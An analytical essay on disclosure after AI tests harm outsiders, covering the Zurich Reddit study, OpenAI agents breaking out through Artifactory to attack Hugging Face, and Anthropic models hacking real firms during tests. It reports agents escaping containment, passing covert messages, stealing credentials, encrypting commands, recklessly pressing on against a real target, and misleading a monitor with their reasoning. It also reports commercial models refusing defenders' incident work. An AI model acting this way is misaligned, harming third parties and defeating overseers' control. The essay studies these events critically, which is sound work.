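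Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, it covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation. One reason was that the topic never came up for 40 per cent of the covert group.

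None of these studies fully replaces the Zurich one. Velez and colleagues paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, and people who sign up for a study may behave differently from people arguing on a forum in their own time. Their study also came after the Zurich one. But the moderators pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI had recently tested persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its users. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that the Zurich finding agreed with earlier laboratory experiments. Asking for consent would have made the Zurich study somewhat less realistic, but the main result would probably have been the same.

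AI Village had a better reason to involve people who had not agreed. Its organisers wanted to know whether agents could run a shop or organise an event, which depends on how real customers and venues respond. Volunteers would probably be more patient. But this doesn't justify sending the thank-you notes, because the organisers could still have seen what the agents chose to write, and to whom, if a person had to approve each message before it was sent.

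### Who decides that the harm is small

In both cases, the people who benefited from the test also estimated its harm to others, as the Minnesota researchers had done with the Linux kernel. Binksmith expected the wasted time to be "pretty minimal", and the Zurich researchers maintained that their bot "did little harm". They may have been right about the harm to each person, since a thank-you note takes a minute to read and users of r/changemyview had asked for counterarguments.

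Some of the harm also fell on the community as a whole. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. Her comments appear in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), which spells her name Sara. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) also listed the marginalised groups whose members the AI had impersonated among those harmed.

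The strongest part of the objection is that the researchers broke the forum's rules. They could not have asked 3.8 million people for consent, but they could have asked the moderators, who said they would have declined. The forum's ban on undisclosed AI already amounted to a refusal. The researchers knew about the ban and decided that their topic was important enough to break it.

### What telling people afterwards can repair

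One of the American conditions for skipping consent is that researchers tell people afterwards. This can correct false beliefs. For example, a user who changed their mind because of a rape survivor's story can reconsider after learning that the survivor did not exist. But disclosure can't give back the time the user spent or undo what they confided in reply. Somebody who had argued with one of the accounts in November found out five months later.

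Disclosure also upsets people who would never have known, so a researcher can claim that staying silent is kinder. But the distrust that followed was justified. The notice made it possible for the moderators to complain and gave the committee more reason to change its practice, though most of the benefit went to people in future studies.

How people are told also matters. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave symbolic awards to more than 2,000 Reddit users between April 2025 and January 2026 without their consent, partly through automated accounts that posed as human. They decided against telling these users by private message, reasoning that people see so much content that they would hardly remember the award. They planned a general Reddit post listing the accounts instead. This reasoning is weak, because someone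 who has forgotten an award is even less likely to recognise it from a general post, if they see the post at all, while a private message could link to the award. The harm in this case was slight, but researchers who had caused more harm could use the same excuse.

The e-mail told Pike that an AI had sent it, so he needed no debriefing, but he was still angry. Labelling AI messages avoids deceiving people but doesn't help those who did not want to be contacted.

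### Whether publishing adds to the wrong

The moderators argued that publishing the paper would reward the intrusion and encourage others to copy it. The university thought the findings were too valuable to suppress. The downside of dropping the paper is that the draft's striking figures still circulate and, as The Atlantic noted, probably nobody will ever fully assess them.

The moderators objected to the researchers getting a paper out of the experiment, but they published a detailed account of it themselves. The released comments made Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis possible. An evaluator that harms outsiders can likewise give up the paper or the test score and still publish what it did to them.

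Publishing everything can also make the harm worse by exposing private information. Willison used AI Village's open logs to reconstruct the Pike episode minute by minute, but he had to black out Pike's e-mail address before quoting them. Anyone who wrote back to an agent risked having the reply published too.

### The state of the debate in June 2026

Until the summer of 2026, these disputes were about research ethics or nuisance. In May, Willison criticised another experiment, in which an agent made ordering mistakes and sent suppliers e-mails headed "EMERGENCY" to fix them. It also wasted police time with poor diagrams. Willison said such tests "steal time from people" and wanted a human to approve any action that affected outsiders.

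Some researchers had plans for telling people. The Zurich group's study included its disclosure step, and Oda and colleagues had their Reddit post. But each plan covered a single study and only the people its researchers had chosen to approach, so neither would have helped the bicycle shop owner, whom an agent reached by accident. The r/changemyview moderators had asked that researchers get permission in advance, and none of their demands covered notifying strangers after an accident.

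Some people still supported testing AI in the outside world. In an episode recorded on 3 July, the podcast host Wiblin (2026) counted AI Village, and a real café and shop managed by AI, among the best attempts so far to measure how models cope with messy work. According to a note on the episode, he recorded it before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

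## OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

When Wiblin recorded that episode on 3 July, OpenAI's agents had controlled part of its test infrastructure for a week, and the company's security staff had already investigated them once. Over the next ten days the agents broke into Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own test had caused the intrusion, and told the public the next day.

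### Warnings inside the company

Most of the dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, and the account of events inside the company is OpenAI's own. The trouble began in Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages. OpenAI ran a copy so that agents without internet access could install software. In May, agents in training discovered that they could leave files there for other agents to read, and they began using it as an unofficial message board. On 26 May they also used it to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access.

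Also on 26 May, agents on an unrelated research job found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly. The agents used such tokens to create a repository and a small relay program on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI's agents were therefore using strangers' accounts 46 days before they broke into Hugging Face itself, though OpenAI has no evidence that the two incidents were connected.

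On 27 June a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation with 898 hacking tasks. They saw agents using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

The agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before. OpenAI found out only on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the program and knocked it offline. Staff then revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt Artifactory and, on 6 July, reported the flaw to JFrog. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight agents were on the internet again.

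### The affected party publishes first

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran their own commands on 41 servers, and took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without outside help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended, described an attack by an autonomous AI agent and advised users to replace their access tokens. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know which model was involved. It thought the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an unrestricted model that anyone could download.

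OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether the intruder had reached its data.

On 19 July another OpenAI alert flagged unusual use of credentials inside the company's own network, which the agents were by then attacking. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it had caused the breach.

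OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, was less clear about this. It said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which was true of the alert on 19 July, but by then the agents had been out of Hugging Face for six days. On 24 July Reuters reported that OpenAI had realised its role only after Hugging Face's notice. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, which carried the Reuters findings, reported that an OpenAI spokeswoman complained of "several inaccuracies" but declined to specify them. OpenAI's August chronology agrees with Reuters that Hugging Face's notice came first.

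The companies might have made the connection on 17 July if they had compared technical traces. But Hugging Face may not yet have found the server name, and a victim has good reason not to share evidence with every customer who asks.

Publishing early helped users, who could replace their tokens within days, and OpenAI's staff, who had a known incident to compare with what they found on 20 July. But Hugging Face could not say that the intrusion came from a test, so for five days its customers and the police it had contacted had to consider that a criminal gang or a foreign government might be responsible. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, thought the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

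Hugging Face's notice also makes OpenAI's promptness hard to judge. By 20 July the intrusion was public, Hugging Face had told the FBI, and its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long. An evaluator faces much less pressure to disclose when the victim hasn't noticed the harm, as in the bicycle-shop example.

### Where the days went

| From | To | Time | What the delay mainly depended on |
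|---|---|---|---|
| Agents enter Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face publishes its notice, 16 July | 5 days | Hugging Face's detection, repairs and decision to publish |
| Agents enter Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI receives an alert, 19 July | 8 days | OpenAI's detection |
| OpenAI receives an alert, 19 July | OpenAI makes the link and tells Hugging Face, 20 July | 1 day | OpenAI's investigation |
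| OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | OpenAI tells the public, 21 July | 1 day | OpenAI's decision to speak |
| OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | OpenAI mentions accounts on other services, 28 July | 8 days | Partly investigation, partly a decision |

OpenAI made its public statement ten days after the break-in, and its poor detection accounts for eight of those days. Deciding to publish sooner would have saved a day at most. Faster detection could have cut the intrusion short, or at least let OpenAI tell Hugging Face what was attacking it while the attack continued.

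The delay over the other accounts is harder to excuse. On 20 July, responders found the Hugging Face credentials in files from somebody's account on another service. So OpenAI knew that its agents had misused at least one other outsider's account, but its statement the next day mentioned only Hugging Face. When it mentioned the other accounts on 28 July, it presented them as findings from its continuing review. It may have wanted to check the facts or warn the owners first, but it could have said on 21 July, without naming anyone, that its agents had used other people's accounts.

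These intervals start on 11 July. Hugging Face heard from OpenAI about the agents 23 days after 27 June, when staff looked at the agents' activity and let the test continue. Slow detection explains less of this longer delay, because a monitoring tool had raised an alarm and people had read it.

### JFrog, Modal and "Organization 1"

Parties besides Hugging Face also needed to hear from OpenAI. JFrog had to fix its software, account owners had to secure the accounts that agents had misused, and the services hosting those accounts had to check for wider damage.

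OpenAI told JFrog first. It reported the original Artifactory flaw on 6 July, a day after finding that agents had taken control of the program, and reported others after the agents used new flaws to get out again. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says that OpenAI told it "responsibly and immediately". JFrog was writing about a customer, but the dates support its description if the delay is counted from 5 July. JFrog could have received the first report nine days earlier if the responders of 27 June had investigated further. Willison noted on 28 July that JFrog's release notes listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI. By then, JFrog had released a fix and told customers who ran their own copies of Artifactory to upgrade.

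Coordinated vulnerability disclosure worked as designed here. OpenAI did not name the flawed program in its 21 July statement because JFrog was still working on a patch, and named it a week later, once the patch was out. OpenAI has a written policy for reporting flaws in software it uses, so its staff had a procedure to follow. The August report only promises to settle who makes the decision to tell the victims of a test. JFrog was first notified on 6 July, two weeks before Hugging Face, though the comparison is a little unfair because the agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face on that date.

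A customer of the cloud company Modal ran a hacking benchmark on its service and left the program open to the internet. The agents took over the program and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. On 28 July, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agent had accessed Modal's systems. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) says that Hugging Face quietly edited its own report on 29 July to make clear that the customer's program had been compromised, not Modal's infrastructure. The distinction is important for Modal because it sells secure hosting.

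OpenAI refers to another service only as "Organization 1". Agents found a user's login details for it in a public archive and used the account from 9 to 13 July to store stolen credentials and attack files. Some of this material was open to the public. OpenAI began removing it after the alert on 19 July. It found no sign of harm to Organization 1 beyond the misuse of that account.

Withholding Organization 1's name seems reasonable, because its own security had not failed and Modal's experience shows how easily people assume that a named service was hacked. The account's user had a stronger need to know, because anyone else who found the archive could have logged in to the account. On 28 July OpenAI promised to keep notifying "service owners directly", which leaves each service to warn its own users.

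It's also unclear how quickly these warnings went out. OpenAI's technical report times the agents' actions to the minute but doesn't date the company's notices to Modal or Organization 1. Outsiders can check that Hugging Face heard on the day OpenAI made the link, but not whether anyone else whose account the agents used heard as quickly.

### The statements of 21, 28 and 29 July

The statement of 21 July established the most important fact, that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. It identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and said they had been looking for the answers to ExploitGym. It did not say when OpenAI had found out or mention any earlier warnings.

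The statement was titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", an odd way to describe one company's software breaking into another company. It also used the incident to invite security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins called it "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The complaint about tone is fair, but the statement came out a day after OpenAI made the link, and waiting longer to word the apology better would have left Hugging Face's users uncertain for longer.

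Pressure for more detail grew over the following week. On 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report but set no date, as Fortune (2026) reported. Four days later it added seven points to its original statement. Some of them supplied missing facts:

- Artifactory was the program through which the models had reached the internet.
- The agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, one as a relay and one for storage. They had only read from the other two.
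- They had also accessed "a few accounts" during other evaluations.

OpenAI mentioned other evaluations in the update, which meant that the problem went beyond one week in July, but it said no more about those accounts.

OpenAI also said in the update that the unnamed model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, although the term "pre-release" had suggested otherwise. It had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted access to it. On 29 July, OpenAI shut down another version from the same family that it had missed earlier.

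On 29 July OpenAI added that the security company CrowdStrike had been checking its findings since the early days of the response. It also said that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, would publish their own assessment of the models' behaviour. The update contained no new information for affected parties about what the agents had done to them, but it meant the public would not have to rely on OpenAI alone.

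None of the three statements gave the date when OpenAI realised its role, and Forlini listed it among the open questions on 29 July. OpenAI's staff gave the date at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, where they also described the message board and the earlier attacks on Artifactory in public for the first time. Reuters had already reported in July that agents had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's restrictions.

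Disclosure in stages was the right choice here. If OpenAI had waited until it could explain everything, Hugging Face's users would have learned the source of the incident on 26 August, 36 days later than they did. However, early versions contain mistakes, and readers need to see what has changed. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that making corrections is not a failure, but changing a claim silently would be. OpenAI dated each of its July updates. Hugging Face changed what it had written about Modal without announcing the edit. The change was accurate and helped Modal, but anyone who had read the first version had no reason to look again.

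### What Hugging Face had to work out alone

Until 20 July, Hugging Face had to investigate without the best evidence, the agents' transcripts on OpenAI's computers. It had its server logs and some of the agents' logs, which it had retrieved from the hijacked program on Modal while fighting off the intrusion. The later report that Schneier quotes describes about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents had encrypted many of their commands, and Hugging Face had to decipher them before it could tell what the agents had taken.

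Hugging Face wanted AI models to do much of this reading. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests, which had to include real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face's first notice did not say whose models these were. Its later report named Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which it said had "refused a large part of that work" (quoted by Forlini).

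The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. It said the model did in hours what would usually take days, and that the stolen credentials in the logs were never sent outside the company. SANS, which trains security staff, thought the refusals deserved more attention than the break-in.

The refusals matter for disclosure because an affected party can't warn others until it knows what the intruder touched. On 16 July Hugging Face was still working out whether anyone's data had been involved, and could only promise to contact people if necessary. It eventually concluded that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking benchmarks, and had read some technical records of searches. If Hugging Face had lacked a model of its own, its customers would probably have waited longer for that answer, and a small company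 in the same position might never have found out what was accessed.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that in an active incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". His business depends on open models, so he had a commercial reason to make this point. Hugging Face was more cautious in its notice, which said the problem was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. A filter would soon be useless if it let through anyone who claimed to be a victim.

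OpenAI's remedy was to add Hugging Face to its programme for vetted security teams, which gives them better access to its models for defensive work. That may help in future incidents. In July, though, a list of what the agents had taken and where they had put it would have been more useful than a more cooperative model, and only OpenAI could have supplied that list.

Besides private help, Delangue wanted OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also asked for the agents' logs with sensitive parts removed. He told Fortune (2026) that reading such logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring".

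### Whether OpenAI should have acted sooner

The main criticism of OpenAI concerns the weeks before the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some signs that its agents were breaking out and failed to act on others. Forlini judged OpenAI's monitoring inadequate in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

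OpenAI's explanation, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is that it did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant for containment. A team had seen both in late May, but the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered.

This is believable for 5 July. The leaders saw a compromised program and treated it as an ordinary security breach. Within about a day, they took it offline, closed the hole and told the manufacturer. Their mistake was to restart the hacking tests on 7 July with the same kind of agents, which looked for another hole and found one. If the tests had stayed off for another week while somebody asked why the agents were doing this, the break-in of 11 July would probably not have happened.

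The explanation is less convincing for 27 June. According to OpenAI's own chronology, the responders that day recognised the message board and saw that agents were using Artifactory to move around the network. They knew most of what the leaders did not know eight days later. Whoever decided to let the run continue had enough information to pause it. Alarms are normal in a hacking test, and everything the responders saw was happening inside OpenAI, but ExploitGym did not call for agents in separate runs to pass each other messages or attack the company's own software store.

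OpenAI might also have been able to warn Hugging Face earlier. On 27 June it had no intrusion at Hugging Face to report, but it could have traced the forbidden internet access that its team had noticed in May. That search might have turned up the Hugging Face tokens that other agents had used on 26 May. OpenAI could then have told Hugging Face that AI agents were using its customers' exposed tokens and looking for test files on its site. Hugging Face could have revoked those tokens and searched for others. On 10 July the agents found 14 more tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, and they used some of the exposed credentials in the attack. An early warning might only have slowed the agents down, because they also relied on flaws that Hugging Face didn't know it had.

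OpenAI has accepted some of the blame. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have". OpenAI admitted a failure only in the blog post. The outside investigators can't determine whether OpenAI should have responded earlier, because Redwood Research says that the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation process were outside the scope of their investigation.

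OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident. But in July it already had similar monitors on many of its training runs and wasn't using them on these evaluations.

Under OpenAI's new rules, the most serious alerts go to staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. That would have changed the outcome on 27 June if somebody had rated the alert as serious. The rules also call for OpenAI to decide who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate", but set no deadline for sending them.

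## Anthropic's search of its past tests, July to September 2026

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July gave other developers a reason to check whether their models had done something similar. Anthropic began reviewing records of its past tests on 23 July, and by the next day it had found three break-ins that nobody at the company had noticed when they happened.

### One week in July

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. On 23 July, the first day of the review, it found transcripts suggesting that some models had reached it, and stopped all its hacking tests. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, involving six runs. On 27 July it contacted the three organisations affected and Irregular, the contractor whose test environment had the live internet connection. It published an account on 30 July.

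The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so at least one victim received no warning for about three months. The search and the weekend took up four days of that time. For the rest of it, the evidence was in transcripts that nobody had searched.

Four of the six runs affected the same company, which had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the flag in the simulated network, so it attacked the real company's website, took credentials and accessed several hundred rows of live data.

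In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious package on PyPI. One of the 15 systems that ran it was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the scanner's credentials back to the model, which used them to get further into that company's systems.

In the remaining run, an internal research model lost contact with its simulated target, scanned roughly 9,000 other targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic counted only that company as an affected party, not the owners of the other machines scanned. That seems right, because strangers scan internet-connected machines all the time, and most owners could do nothing useful if told about a scan.

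### A duty to look

The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, and probably would never have found out if Anthropic hadn't searched for them. This is a problem for any rule that only requires evaluators to tell victims what they know, because an evaluator that never searches its transcripts has nothing to disclose. It also avoids headlines like PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), which resulted from Anthropic's search.

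The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly points out that legal reporting duties begin when a company knows about an incident, and that finding out can be expensive. The article is about the much larger search that Anthropic ran later, which it calls an exercise that "almost no other developer could run".

That is a fair description of the larger search, but a weak reason not to search at all. The number of transcripts grows with the number of tests, so an evaluator with the resources to run the tests usually has enough to search the results. A first pass can also take fairly little effort. In the larger search, a scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, ruled out 98 per cent of the transcripts before a model had to read any of them. The July review, despite its faults, found three incidents in two days.

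Privacy is a better reason for caution. An evaluator has to keep transcripts in order to search them, and the transcript of a break-in contains whatever the model took. But this is a reason to search soon after each test, when the victim can still act on the findings, rather than to delete transcripts unread.

Searching only a sample of transcripts would not be enough. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts after the tests. It did not give the sample's size. If the sample had been a random 10 per cent of transcripts, it would have had a 10 per cent chance of including an incident that happened in a single run, and only a 34 per cent chance of including the incident that happened in four runs at least once.

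Samples of transcripts work well for learning how models usually behave. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how reading transcripts helps the institute check its claims about what models can do and understand how agents fail. Patterns that matter for those purposes normally appear in many runs. An evaluator looking for harm to third parties has to search every run that could have affected the outside world, because the harm may appear in only one.

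Evaluators therefore seem to owe outsiders a search of past tests as well as a warning. Only the evaluator and its contractors have the transcripts, and the evaluator chose to run the test. Evaluators should search routinely, and again whenever they learn of a fault that could have affected earlier tests. In July, Anthropic only encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews, and its own review had depended on another company's accident becoming public.

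### Victims who are hard to reach

Anthropic wrote that it had notified all three organisations on 27 July, but then added that it had reached only two and was still trying to contact the third. An evaluator should report separately whether it has sent a notice and whether anyone at the company has read it, because an unread notice doesn't warn anyone.

By 9 September Anthropic had notified every affected party, though it did not say when or how it reached the third organisation. Evaluators who have trouble reaching an affected organisation could ask its hosting provider to pass on a message, or contact a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Anthropic has not said whether it tried either.

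Anthropic published its July account while the third organisation was still unaware. This was probably right. The account named no victims, so it gave attackers little help in finding them, and a delay would have left other developers without a reason to check their own tests.

The package on PyPI raised a different problem, because Anthropic could not be sure who had installed it. Anthropic told the PyPI team about the package and supplied indicators the team could use to look for related accounts or uploads. The team had less chance of warning everyone who had downloaded the package, since people don't need an account to install software from PyPI.

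The best way to reach unknown users is a public notice that names the package, so that they can check their own records. Anthropic did not publish the name in July, as the software-security company Corgea (2026) pointed out. By late November Fiedler, PyPI's security engineer, had not published an incident report about the package on the registry's blog either. He had announced that PyPI now rejects disposable e-mail addresses, the kind the model had used to register, but his summary of the change did not mention Anthropic.

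It is hard to see what Anthropic protected by leaving out the package's name. The package was gone, and its name alone would not have revealed which companies had installed it. Anthropic may have had a reason, such as keeping the test usable, but it didn't give one.

The lack of detail also caused trouble for companies that had nothing to do with the incident. StepSecurity analyses suspicious packages, so it fitted Anthropic's description of the security company. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic Incident*, wrote that several people had asked whether StepSecurity was the victim. Nobody had contacted the company, but it didn't want to assume from this that it was safe, so it asked Anthropic and got a written answer that it was not one of the three. Sharma's post also advertises StepSecurity's products, but the question was reasonable, and every similar company had the same reason to ask. An evaluator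 that withholds a victim's name should at least tell readers where to send such questions.

Anthropic's count of three affected organisations left out the owners of the 14 other systems that ran the package. In September Anthropic said it believed that all 15 systems belonged to security companies, which had installed the package on purpose in isolated environments. If so, the owners of the other 14 probably lost nothing. Anthropic did not make clear whether those owners were among the affected parties it had notified.

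### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic announced a fourth incident on 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It happened in January, three months before the earliest of the others, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

In that test, the model accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and between those attempts it got into a stranger's system, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. It also changed the system's settings to make access easier. Unless the owner changed them back, the system may have stayed more exposed until Anthropic got in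 touch at least six months later.

The July search missed this incident because the transcript was not among the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed. To save time, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search for transcripts, and the agent missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while preparing records for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents independently, and might not have found them otherwise.

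Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from training runs, tests unrelated to hacking, and subagents (agents started by other agents). The first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude read those and found the four known incidents again, but no others "of similar or worse severity". Anthropic didn't say whether there were less serious ones.

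Anthropic also gave fewer dates this time than in July, when readers could see that three days had passed between identifying the incidents and contacting the victims. For the January incident, it said only that it told the affected party after the discovery. Its post of 31 August still referred to three incidents, although its staff had found the missing transcripts that month. The staff may not have finished reading them by then, but outsiders can't tell without a date.

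### What else changed

| | Account of 30 July | Account of 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Three, in six runs | Four, in seven runs |
| Harm to the company that Opus 4.7 attacked | Credentials taken and several hundred rows of data reached | Also e-mail addresses and chat histories downloaded, and a user account deleted |
| Time the package was public | About one hour | About 90 minutes, corrected the next day to less than an hour |
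| Systems that ran the package | 15, including a security company's scanner | 15, all probably run by security companies |
| Systems the research model entered | One company's application | Several neighbouring systems, corrected the next day to one |
| Explanation | Mostly an operational failure | An operational failure that exposed biased reasoning and recklessness |

The number of systems that ran the package stayed at 15. The figure for how long the package was public changed twice and ended up close to the original.

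The deleted account is a more important addition. A company whose data has been copied needs to change its passwords and warn its users, but if a model has also deleted something, the company needs to restore it. The model counted 433 users in the database, and the chat histories belonged to them as well as the company. Anthropic may have given the company these details privately in July, but anyone who read only the public description would have thought the model had just looked at the data and taken it.

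Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed most. In July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test). In this explanation, the models had relied on their instructions and mistakenly treated the real systems as part of the simulation. This explanation was also less damaging to Anthropic's product, since it mostly blamed the test's set-up.

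By 31 August, Anthropic was describing both an operational failure and two faults in the models. On 9 September, it withdrew its July explanation. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to complete the task.

The main evidence came from experiments on the PyPI run. Anthropic showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during the run to a separate copy of the model, without the context. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to have come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model became more likely to say that it was real, but went ahead about as often. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet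 stopped it from uploading the package by the route it had planned. The hints should have made more difference if the model had simply been misled by its instructions.

Another experiment weakened the most encouraging part of the July account. The research model had stopped when it recognised a real company, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested that newer models might behave better. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, so the original stop may just have been chance.

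The July explanation implied that an evaluator could prevent such incidents by checking the connection and giving the model accurate instructions. But if a model tends to explain away signs that its target is real, the risk extends to evaluators that deliberately give it internet access, as AISI had done.

### Publishing early and correcting later

As with OpenAI's July statements, waiting for a full account would have left the public uninformed for weeks, in this case another 41 days. Anthropic could have told the victims privately in the meantime, but other evaluators with similar set-ups might have kept testing, and PyPI's users would have heard nothing.

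Waiting longer to disclose would not have guaranteed accuracy. The September assessment took weeks, and Anthropic still had to correct two facts about the harm the next day. The July account, which took a week, had been right or nearly right on both.

Anthropic's serious mistakes in July were assuming that its search was complete and accepting the models' own account of what they believed. In September it acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis, and said that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the early analysis. But it could have disclosed just as quickly, and more carefully, by reporting that the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation and leaving open whether they believed it.

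An early account should therefore stick to what happened, who was affected and what they need to do. Affected parties need these facts first, and an evaluator can usually establish them before it understands the cause. The account should also describe how the search worked, so that readers know what it might have missed.

Anthropic handled the corrections of 10 September well. It added a dated note with both the old and the new versions, so readers could see what had changed, which they couldn't do when Hugging Face quietly edited its report about Modal. Anthropic did less well with the July post, which it had promised to update if any details changed. The only correction marked on it, dated 3 August, concerns the name of OpenAI's test, so somebody who finds the post through a search engine will still read about three incidents and the withdrawn explanation. A line at the top with a link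 to the September assessment would have fixed this.

Even a well-marked correction doesn't reach everyone. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* compares the two accounts in detail but gives the time as 90 minutes, the figure that Anthropic withdrew a day after publishing it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction of its own, a note explaining that the models had not "escaped".

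### What a clean search is worth

METR also did an initial scan of its own tests and reported on 31 August that it "currently" had no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party (METR, 2026). It promised a more detailed update soon, but its list of publications did not include one as of 23 November.

METR's statement is better than silence, which could mean either that an evaluator found nothing or that it never looked. But METR did not say how many runs it had scanned, what it had searched for or which tests it had left out. Those details matter because a search can miss incidents. Anthropic's July search found three, but there were more.

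In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, Raftari (2026) argues that a clean review is weak evidence unless the organisation can show that its transcripts are complete, its logs are reliable and its search is sensitive enough. He also calls for independent validation. To illustrate the effect of coverage with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an evaluator's records contain an incident. If a search has an 80 per cent chance of finding it, a clean result lowers the chance that there was an incident to about 5 per cent. If the search leaves out half of the relevant transcripts, a clean result lowers it only to about 13 per cent.

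The quality of the search is harder to judge than its coverage. Anthropic's larger search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but a search that catches half of all incidents would still have about a one in sixteen chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew about those four when it designed the search. A better check would be to hide invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

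A model used to search the transcripts can also be misled by the reasoning in them. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the PyPI run, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning persuaded it that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, the rate rose to about 50 per cent. The same monitor would probably have missed the research model's break-in if that model had not remarked on the harm. An evaluator that uses a model for its search should have it read the actions separately from the explanations.

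A search that finds nothing is also much weaker evidence if the agent could have edited the logs. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, but in October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up misbehaviour, and recommended treating the tools that record their activity as security-critical.

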